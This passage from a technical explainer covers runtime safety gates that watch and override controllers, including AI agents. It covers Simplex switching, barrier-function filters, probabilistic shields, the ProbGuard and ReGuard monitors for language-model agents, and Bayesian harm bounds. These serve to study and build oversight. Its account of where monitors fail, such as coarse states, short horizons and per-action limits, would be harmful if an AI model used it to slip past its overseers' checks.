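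To find out when an automatic recovery becomes a nuisance, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers measured how much time was left at that moment before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as their criterion. If an automatic recovery begins with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have acted. The 1.5 seconds therefore marks the earliest acceptable point for a switch, while the reactor's 172 °C marks the latest safe one. A switching rule is usable only if the earliest acceptable point comes before the latest safe point.

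According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. The 2016 rescue shows that the recovery can work in service, but neither the rescue nor the reliability figure establishes what share of crashes the system prevents.

Several dangers may also require different backups at the same time. A single system that handles both ground and mid-air collisions can rule out any maneuver that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Separate backups are easier to verify and upgrade, but the gate then has to rank them. For example, it might prioritize avoiding the ground, even if that means crossing a no-fly boundary.

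### Checking the backup as it runs

Classic Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many systems there is no direct way to do this. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At every step, the backup controller produces a plan that begins with the main controller's proposed command and ends with a command that the system can safely repeat for ever. For the reactor, a plan might be "25 litres a minute for one second, then full cooling".

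The gate simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the gate stores it and carries out its first command, which is the agent's own. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the gate discards the plan and carries out the next command from the previously stored plan, which passed an earlier check. The agent regains control when a later plan passes.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the gate never accepts an unsafe one. A gate could meet that condition by rejecting every new plan, but this would make the agent useless. They therefore also proved that the agent keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

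They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. When 15 aircraft had to cross a circle, the networks alone caused a collision. With the gate, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

### Returning control, and the cost of switching

In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. That is safe, but permanent full cooling would ruin the batch. If the gate returned control as soon as the temperature fell below 172 °C, the agent might cut the coolant again and trigger another switch within seconds. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out valves and motors. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

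The simplest remedy is a gap between the two thresholds. The reactor's gate could switch to full cooling at 172 °C and return control only at 165 °C. Phan and colleagues also tried simulating what the main controller would do over a period ahead and returning control only if it would not trigger another switch in that time. They used this method for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas.

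Switching too early is also a problem, because the agent loses control in situations it could have handled. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured how early a gate took over from the main controller of a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In simulation, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. They had two backup controllers, a slow one that could recover from more positions and a fast one that recovered sooner. With a single backup, the gate took over when the robot was on average about 0.4 metres off the path, less than halfway to the limit. With both, the average rose to 0.44 metres, which gave the main controller slightly more room.

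### Correcting the action instead

A switch discards the agent's whole command even when a small change would have been enough. A filter makes only that small change. One common kind relies on a control barrier function, written h, which measures the plant's safety margin. It is positive in the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the reactor, h could be 172 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. The filter requires that

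```
dh/dt ≥ −α × h
```

Here dh/dt is the margin's rate of change, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A margin that starts at h(0) is therefore still at least h(0) × e^(−αt) after time t, so it can approach zero but never reach it.

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

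```
choose u to minimise (u − u_des)²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h
and u within the valve's range
```

The agent proposes a flow u_des, and the valve receives a flow u. If u_des already satisfies the condition, the best choice is to leave it unchanged. For many systems, choosing u is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably whenever a solution exists.

Suppose that in a healthy batch the temperature changes by 2.5 − 0.05u °C per minute, where u is in litres a minute, and that α is 0.25 per minute. The condition then gives these limits:

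| Temperature | Margin h | Fastest permitted rise | Lowest permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 °C | 5 °C | 1.25 °C/min | 25 l/min |
| 168 °C | 4 °C | 1.0 °C/min | 30 l/min |
| 170 °C | 2 °C | 0.5 °C/min | 40 l/min |
| 172 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C/min | 50 l/min |

If the agent proposes 25 litres a minute, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged up to 167 °C and raises it to 40 at 170 °C. A switching gate would allow 25 until the batch reached 172 °C and then open the valve fully. With α at 1 per minute, the filter would first intervene at 170.75 °C and then correct more sharply.

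The filter works only if, at every point in the safe region, some permitted command satisfies the condition. If the valve could deliver only 45 litres a minute, the batch would always warm by at least 0.25 °C per minute, and no setting would satisfy the condition at 172 °C. The engineers would have to fit stronger cooling. Lowering the boundary temperature would not help, because in this model a given flow has the same effect at every temperature. The command must also affect dh/dt directly. Brakes change a rover's speed at once but its distance from a wall only later, so the rover's h has to combine speed and distance. Cooling also takes effect after a delay, which the reactor model above ignores, so a realistic h would include the rate of temperature rise. Engineers would still keep the switch to full cooling, in case a batch gives off more heat than the model predicts.

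Hobbs and colleagues present barrier filters as a solution to chatter because the corrected command varies smoothly with the plant's state. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of these filters because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test a filter themselves. Both can be right, because a smooth rule still produces sudden changes in the command when the sensor readings jump.

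Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the system gets closer to danger. Blending avoids sudden changes, but the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

### A learned backup for language-model agents

Many gates on language-model agents can refuse an action but have nothing to put in its place. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a gate called ReGuard that also supplies a replacement. It is a small language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which they trained by trial and error in simulators. Its training target is a safety value:

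```
V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)
```

The margin ℓ is the distance from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cart total. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, so the recoverable region is the set of states where V is zero or more. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. It allows the action if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes the action it rates safest.

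In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed among obstacles, and the model received only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard steered throughout, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8 per cent. A comparison controller with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2 per cent. GPT-5, a 2025 model that received instructions but no special training, succeeded in 39.5 per cent on its minimal thinking setting.

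ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its recovery failed, so it falls far short of the guarantee that a verified backup offers.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the very next step would cause a crash. On its own, this monitor stopped the simulation in time to avoid most crashes, but the car reached its goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, even one that drove almost as well as the best controller when steering the whole way, because recovery was often impossible by the time the monitor raised the alarm. This is the same mistake as switching the reactor at 176 °C. ReGuard avoids much of this problem by training the monitor and the recovery policy together, so the warning depends on what the policy can recover from.

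In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove only five. Three items cost more than $50 each, so the agent had to remove all three. An unguarded Llama model removed only two of them, used its other three removals on cheaper items and checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard brought the total down to $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight carts tested and the unguarded Llama model with five, but eight carts are too few to show which is better.

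In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice raised safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, although it intervened at 62 per cent of steps. The researchers had told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so the test measures how well it persuades the driver, not whether it can find the safe action. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and no such simulator exists for many software tasks.

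### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a gate keeps the plant safe applies to a model of the plant and may not hold for the plant itself. Jäger and colleagues tested a gate that predicted a robot's position one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In a simulation that matched the model exactly, the robot stayed within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. The physical robot had wheel slip and delays, and it strayed 5 to 11 metres from its path under the same rule.

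Predicting half a second ahead fixed most of this, but the version with two backups still broke the limit three times. At 0.75 seconds, no test exceeded 0.7 metres. The longer prediction works because it makes the gate switch earlier, and the researchers found its length by trial rather than by proof. They then let a neural network drive an urban track with the gate predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the network stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the gate intervened briefly about once per run.

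Engineers can also build uncertainty into the model. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If the batch might warm by 0.4 °C per minute more than the reactor model predicts, the filter at 170 °C would have to set 48 litres a minute instead of 40. The filter can still fail if a disturbance falls outside the stated range.

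The other assumptions concern the equipment. If the thermometer can read 1 °C low, the gate has to switch at 171 °C. The 6 °C allowance is enough only while the cooling works as well as it did when the engineers measured it. If scale on the coils raises the required allowance to 9 °C, a batch that passes the check at 171.9 °C can peak at 182.9 °C. If the cooling fails altogether, as it probably did at T2 Laboratories, no switching temperature is low enough.

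The gate also has to finish on time, because each second of delay can add 2 °C. Jäger and colleagues' gate took an average of 0.03 milliseconds and at most 4.1 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle. Neural networks' response times, however, can vary widely on shared hardware. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural controller and the safety functions in isolated partitions of one computer, so that a stalled network could not delay the monitor.

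Engineers can add a margin for each of these errors, but the margins add up. With 1 °C for the thermometer, 3 °C for scale and 2 °C for a second's delay, the reactor would have to switch at 166 °C, and its batches might run too slowly to be worth making. Engineers can instead accept a small probability of overheating, but then the gate must be able to estimate that probability.

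## Computing the probability of reaching an unsafe state

The usual way to estimate the chance that a proposal will lead to overheating is to model the plant as a Markov decision process.

### One cut in coolant, two verdicts

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and probabilities. For each state and action, it lists the states that can follow and how likely each one is. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

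Suppose a coarse model of the reactor has three states: normal, warm and over limit. If the agent cuts the coolant while the batch is warm, the batch goes over the limit at the next step with probability 0.05 and stays warm with probability 0.45. It returns to normal with probability 0.50, because the reaction is sometimes already dying down. A normal batch can't go over the limit in one step.

The risk over one step is therefore 0.05. Over two steps, the batch can also stay warm and overheat in the second minute. If the agent responds to a warm batch by cutting the coolant again, the risk is

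```
0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.0725
```

With an action threshold of 0.06, a gate that looks one minute ahead allows the cut, but one that looks two minutes ahead blocks it.

The result also depends on what happens after the cut. Suppose a warm batch under full cooling goes over the limit with probability 0.01. If full cooling starts whenever the batch is still warm, the two-step risk is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0545, which passes. This is the lowest risk still achievable after the cut, compared with 0.0725 if the agent continues as it began.

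A probabilistic shield uses the lowest achievable risk. The original shields for learning agents refused any action that might end in an unsafe state, however unlikely that was. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed refusing an action only when it raises the probability too far. For a fixed number of steps h, called the horizon, a program can calculate the risk of action a in state s as follows:

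```
risk(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × lowest(s′, h − 1)
lowest(s, h)  = min over a of risk(s, a, h)

lowest(s, h)  = 1 if s is unsafe
lowest(s, 0)  = 0 if s is safe
```

The program starts with the risks at zero steps left, uses them to compute the risks over one step, and continues up to the chosen horizon. The gate then removes every action whose risk exceeds the threshold.

### A limit on each action is not a limit on the total

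The reactor's gate repeats this calculation every minute, each time calculating the risk as if the safest possible actions will follow. If an agent cuts the coolant, finds the batch still warm and proposes cutting it again, the gate allows both cuts because each scores 0.0545, below the threshold of 0.06. However, the risk over the two minutes was 0.0725 from the start.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probabilistic shield that judges one action at a time doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk. It also proves that no gate can both guarantee such a limit and never interfere with an agent that stays within it. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a system moves with equal probability to one of two states, each of which offers a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one state has a total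 risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 1. The gate sees only one of the states in any single run, so it can't tell these agents apart.

A gate that sometimes intervenes unnecessarily can still guarantee that risk stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on every path it didn't take. In their experiments, this shield permitted the same actions as one that tolerates no risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour on those paths and tracks the extra risk the agent has taken. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches a number to each state to carry the safety limit forward,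 and proves that any policy that chooses from the resulting options is safe.

### How far ahead to look

If even the safest coolant setting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of overheating each minute, the risk over a six-hour batch is about 30 per cent. Over an unlimited future, the risk approaches 100 per cent, so a gate that used this figure would block every action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only the risk within a finite horizon.

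A horizon that is too short leaves out later risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that picks one of two roads and must follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can lead to an unsafe state. The risk threshold was 5 per cent. The trained agent ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of episodes with horizons of up to 75 steps, and in none with a horizon of 100 steps.

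Looking further ahead can also make an agent too cautious. In another of their tests, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the agent's average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

Longer horizons also take more computing time. Könighofer and colleagues built a gate for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The gate calculated the risks at the next junction while the snake was moving towards it. Every calculation finished within a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially, and near 30 steps the slowest calculations took minutes. An earlier gate for a similar game calculated all the risks in advance, which took about six hours for a horizon of 10 steps. With Könighofer and colleagues' gate and a 15-step horizon, the agent won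 about 96 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent without the gate.

Engineers can save time by leaving out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. In Jansen and colleagues' tests on the game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots, the model had to include the positions of everything that might collide, but not the record of which rewards the agent had collected. Leaving out that record made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one.

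### When every action is risky

The threshold of 0.06 is absolute, meaning it is the same in every state. Suppose the reactor's coolant supply is partly blocked, so that the safest valve setting carries a risk of 0.30 and the next safest 0.40. An absolute threshold rules out every setting, even though the valve has to be at one of them.

Jansen and colleagues avoid this problem with a threshold relative to the safest available action. They allow an action a if

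```
δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)
```

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, the gate allows anything up to twice as risky as the safest action. It would accept both settings in the blocked reactor. In the ordinary warm batch, where full cooling carries a one-step risk of 0.01, it would refuse the cut at 0.05. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without an option. But the rule sets no ceiling on the risk. If the safest action has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, the rule accepts one with 60 per cent. If the safest action carries no risk, the rule refuses any risk at all, even one in a million.

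Brorholt and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their gate applies an absolute threshold as long as at least one action passes. When none does, it allows only the actions within a small margin of the safest. With a margin of 0.01, it would allow the setting at 0.30 in the blocked reactor and reject the one at 0.40. The gate should also alert an operator when no action passes, because the plant has already exceeded the risk its engineers accepted.

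### ProbGuard: learning the risk from past runs

All these calculations need transition probabilities, and nobody knows those in advance for an agent built on a language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate them from recordings of the agent at work. The system, first called Pro2Guard, comes partly from the team behind AgentSpec. Its latest results date from October 2026. It works in five steps:

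1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot that might leave a stove unattended, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The answers together form a symbolic state. Three questions give at most eight states, and the engineers discard any combination that makes no sense.
2. They run the agent repeatedly, translate each recording, or trace, into a sequence of symbolic states, and count how often each state follows each other state.
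3. They turn the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", or about 17 per cent.
4. While the agent works, a program called PRISM calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the current one. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking.
5. ProbGuard intervenes if the probability is too high.

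The third step includes a correction called smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition the engineers consider possible:

```
P(next state | state) = (times observed + 1) / (visits to state + possible next states)
```

Suppose the recordings contain 100 cuts in coolant during warm batches, none of which led to overheating. Without smoothing, the estimated risk of overheating would be zero. With three possible next states, smoothing makes it 1/103, or about 1 per cent.

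The resulting model is a Markov chain, which does not represent a choice of actions. It describes what the agent usually does, so its estimate corresponds to the reactor's 0.0725 rather than 0.0545. ProbGuard also rates the agent's situation, whereas a probabilistic shield rates each proposed action.

Wang and colleagues state their thresholds as the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a setting of 0.9 is an action threshold of 0.1. In one example, a robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model estimates the probability of harm at 0.14. ProbGuard then adds a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. ProbGuard is only a monitor in this mode, because the agent can ignore the warning. It also has a mode in which it acts as a gate by stopping the task.

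The method can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within ε of the true value. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculated that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. Driving would need 185 to 1,016, but only with a weaker guarantee and without smoothing. With smoothing, the number becomes impractically large, because the car stays in the same symbolic state more than 99.9 per cent of the time and small errors in the rare transitions greatly affect the result. An error of 0.1 is also large for a gate, since an estimated risk of 0.05 could mean a true risk of 0.15.

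Wang and colleagues used only 30 traces per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments. They wanted to find out whether the method is useful with that little data.

### What happened at each threshold

The household robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in a simulated home.

| Response | Action threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
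| Stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the robot prevented almost all harm, but at least 87 per cent of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. A warning at the same threshold left more runs unsafe but preserved most of the robot's usefulness. It was also both safer and more useful than stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.5. The response to an alarm therefore matters about as much as the threshold.

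For driving, Wang and colleagues used Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. ProbGuard raised the alarm before the violation in all seven. They then measured false alarms on drives where nothing went wrong. The table shows three of the seven scenarios:

| Action threshold | Warning before a left-turn collision | Warning before another collision | Warning before running a red light | False alarms on safe drives |
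|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 0.01 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 0.01 s | 75% |
| 0.3 | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 15.15 s | 100% |

The long warnings at 0.3 are of little use, because at that threshold the monitor raised an alarm on every drive, safe or unsafe. At 0.7 there were no false alarms, but two of the three warnings came too late for a car to do much. The results were better in two other scenarios, one at a yellow light and one at a red light, where the warning came more than 13 seconds ahead at every threshold.

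Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the model. The training data may also have contributed, since they learned each model from scenarios chosen because the car tends to break the law in them. In the left-turn scenario, the model gave a slow car with nobody ahead of it a 47 per cent chance of collision, so any threshold below that would trigger an alarm in that situation.

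### Intervals instead of single estimates

An estimate of 0.05 from 20 observations looks the same to the gate as one from 20,000. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval and calculate the risk from the worst values inside it. They work from a fixed set of past data, without letting the agent experiment. The margin on either side of an estimate is

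```
η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )
```

where N is the number of times the action occurred in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that this particular interval misses the true value.

For the reactor, suppose the engineers accept a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the three intervals for the cut in coolant is wrong, and divide that chance equally among the intervals. After 100 observations the margin is 0.14, so the one-step risk could be as high as 0.19 and the gate blocks the cut. Reducing the margin to 0.01, which would bring the worst case down to the threshold of 0.06, takes about 20,500 observations. At one proposal a minute, collecting them would take two weeks, even if every proposal were to cut the coolant in a warm batch. Galesloot and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity and note that other statistical methods may give narrower intervals.

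The gate guarantees, with the stated confidence, that after any action it allows, the agent still has a way to keep its risk within the threshold from that point on. The guarantee doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. It also assumes that the engineers know which transitions are possible and that every state has at least one action the gate allows.

Galesloot and colleagues compared learning methods with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, running each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data was scarce. On the largest task, a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run. The evidence on safety is indirect because they inferred safety from rewards. A negative score showed that an agent could reach an unsafe state, but a positive score didn't rule that out.

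They also found that a fixed threshold admits more actions as data accumulates, because the intervals shrink. For this reason, the original policy with the shield applied performed worse on large datasets than on small ones in some tasks.

Using the worst case can also backfire while an agent is still learning. Brorholt and colleagues updated their intervals during training and found that in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, about 8 per cent of episodes ended unsafe despite the 5 per cent threshold. The agent had settled early on a mediocre route. Because it kept using that route, the data made the route look safer than alternatives it had hardly tried, and the gate then kept the agent on it. An optimistic gate, which uses the best values in each interval, lets the agent try the alternatives. For example, if an action's risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent,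 the optimistic gate allows the action and the worst-case gate blocks it.

### Making risky actions less likely

Some shields reduce the probability of a risky action instead of refusing it. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed one for agents that choose at random among actions, with some more likely than others. Engineers write safety rules in a logic language that accepts uncertain facts, such as "there is an obstacle ahead, with probability 0.8". The shield uses the rules to calculate how likely each action is to be safe, then adjusts the agent's choice:

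```
new P(action) = P(safe | action) × old P(action) / total over all actions
```

Suppose the reactor agent would cut the coolant with probability 0.8 and hold it steady with probability 0.2, and that these actions are safe with probabilities 0.95 and 0.99. After the adjustment, it still cuts the coolant 79 per cent of the time. Even if the cut had a probability of only 0.1 of being safe, the agent would choose it 29 per cent of the time. The method allows for noisy sensors and fits easily into standard training methods, but it doesn't cap the risk of any single action, and it rules out an action only if that action is certain to cause harm.

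These shields usually look just one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends them to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The probability that a manoeuvre is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. If each of ten steps is 99 per cent safe, the manoeuvre is about 90 per cent safe. A neural network learns from experience to estimate the probability for the whole manoeuvre.

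In a simulated town, an agent whose network had trained beforehand committed almost no violations on the larger of two maps. When the network learned alongside the agent, violations were still 87 per cent lower than for an agent that chose the same manoeuvres without a shield. But the researchers assumed that the safety rules were correct and gave the agent perfect sensors, so the tests don't show how well the method works when facts are uncertain.

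### Coarse states and missing events

ProbGuard's calculation took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision for the household robot. Computing the results in advance and storing them reduced this to less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states. In driving, the calculation took about 100 milliseconds, as long as one of the car's control cycles, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it once every ten cycles. Each additional yes-or-no question can double the number of states, so five questions give up to 32 states and 20 give up to about a million. This growth pushes engineers towards coarse models with few questions.

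But a coarse state can combine situations with very different risks. Suppose half of the reactor's warm batches are near 161 °C, where cutting the coolant carries a risk of 0.01, and half are near 171 °C, where the risk is 0.09. A model that classifies them all as "warm" estimates the risk at 0.05, so a one-step gate with a threshold of 0.06 allows the cut in every warm batch, including those near 171 °C. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't separate the two groups. Splitting "warm" into two states would, but each state would have half as many observations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse model can also leave out delayed effects and relevant history, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover such mistakes.

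Rare events cause a different problem, because they may never appear in the recordings. If cutting the coolant overheats one warm batch in 20, there is a 21 per cent chance that 30 observations will include no overheating. Smoothing would then put the risk at 1/33, or 3 per cent, even if the true risk were one in a million, because with so few observations the estimate depends more on the smoothing than on the reactor. An interval would show how uncertain the estimate is, but the gate may then refuse nearly every action.

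Smoothing and intervals don't help when the engineers have ruled out a transition or omitted a state from the model. A model that recorded only temperature and coolant flow would have treated the Louisville batch, whose vent valve was stuck shut, like any other batch with the same readings, and would have estimated its risk from batches with working vents.

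## Bounding the risk when the right model is unknown

Engineers who build a Markov model of the reactor assume they have chosen the right states and transitions, even if they put intervals around the probabilities. But several models may fit the same records and give different predictions.

### Two theories about the coils

Suppose the engineers don't know whether scale has built up on the cooling coils, and at first think it's as likely as not. They then collect a week of temperature readings that are nine times as likely with clean coils as with scaled ones. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's starting weight, called its prior, by the probability of the data if that theory is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated weight, called the posterior, is 0.9 for clean coils and 0.1 for scaled coils.

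The agent now proposes to cut the coolant. The cut would overheat the batch with probability 0.001 if the coils are clean and 0.2 if they have scale. The average, weighted by the posterior, is

```
0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209
```

With an action threshold of 0.05, the gate allows the cut, although there is a one in ten chance that the real risk is 0.2, four times the threshold. Scale also persists between batches, so if it is present, making the same cut in ten batches would overheat at least one with probability 0.89.

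Averaging can be reasonable. If the weights are right, about 2 per cent of such cuts across many reactors with the same records would end in overheating, and a company that could absorb those losses might accept them. Averaging is harder to defend when even one accident is unacceptable or when the weights are doubtful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for keeping several competing explanations, because a system that ignores the alternatives can be overconfident as well as wrong.

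*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule the right member. If the gate instead acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also has to account for their weights.

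### The cautious theory

For each proposal, the gate looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

```
τ̃ = the theory τ with the largest P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)
risk estimate = P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)
```

Here D is the data so far, and P(τ | D) is the posterior weight of theory τ. The context x is the current state and the proposed action. H equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

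For the cut in coolant, the product of weight and harm probability is 0.0009 for the clean-coil theory and 0.02 for the scale theory, so the scale theory is the cautious one. The gate uses that theory's harm probability of 0.2, without multiplying it by the theory's weight, and blocks the cut. It would keep using the scale theory until further readings reduced its weight to about 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this estimate is never too low (their Proposition 3.3). If τ* is the true theory, there is some number of observations N after which

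```
P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)
```

The result requires that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior. If another theory still has a larger product of posterior and predicted risk, its predicted risk must be higher, since its posterior is smaller.

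The proposition doesn't give the value of N, and before that point the estimate can be too low. Suppose the coils do have scale, but an unlucky run of readings has reduced the scale theory's weight to 0.004. Its product is then 0.0008, which is less than the clean-coil theory's 0.000996, so the gate would estimate the risk at 0.001 when it is really 0.2.

### When observations depend on one another

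A reactor's readings are not independent. Each temperature depends on the one before, and the agent's choices change as it learns. With dependent data the true theory may never come out on top, but it is unlikely to lose most of its starting weight. Bengio and colleagues' other method relies on this. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps some of them:

```
keep theory n if w(n) ≥ α × (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n))
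risk estimate = highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories kept
```

The posterior weight of the nth theory in the ranking is w(n), and the engineers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A small α keeps many theories, which makes the gate cautious. With α at 1, only the most plausible theory remains.

In the reactor, the gate always keeps the clean-coil theory, and it keeps the scale theory if α is at most 0.1. With α at 0.02, the risk estimate is 0.2 and the gate blocks the cut. With α at 0.2, the estimate is 0.001, lower than the average of 0.0209, so a method meant to be cautious can be less cautious than averaging.

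To get a guarantee, the engineers choose δ, the chance they accept that the method fails, and then set

```
α < δ × P(τ*)
```

where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory. Proposition 4.5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every proposal. Both coil theories started at 0.5, so a δ of 0.05 requires α to be below 0.025. The guarantee covers the whole run, which matters for a gate that checks 10,000 proposals a week. But it concerns the accuracy of the estimates and doesn't limit the total risk of all the actions the gate allows.

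The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's weight, 1/P(τ* | D), which doesn't rise on average if the data come from the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that investors can't expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever growing twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it when the price reached that level, and expect to make money. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior, which for the reactor is 0.025. If the weight stays above that level, an α below 0.025 keeps the true theory in the set, so the highest risk in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

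They also give a simpler bound that doesn't need the set. It divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ × P(τ*). For the cut in coolant this gives 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, four times the estimate from the set. With a smaller prior, the simpler bound can exceed 1, in which case it gives no information about the risk.

### A test with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these gates on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list of the same length had a 1, and each payout varied randomly around that average. A payout above a fixed limit made the bandit explode and ended the episode, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.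 Episodes otherwise lasted up to 25 choices. The agent started by giving equal weight to 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each gate at several action thresholds. For comparison, one gate used the true probability of an explosion, which would be unknown in practice. If a gate blocked every arm, the episode ended.

| How the gate estimated the risk | Explosions | Reward |
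|---|---|---|
| True probability | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over theories | None at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
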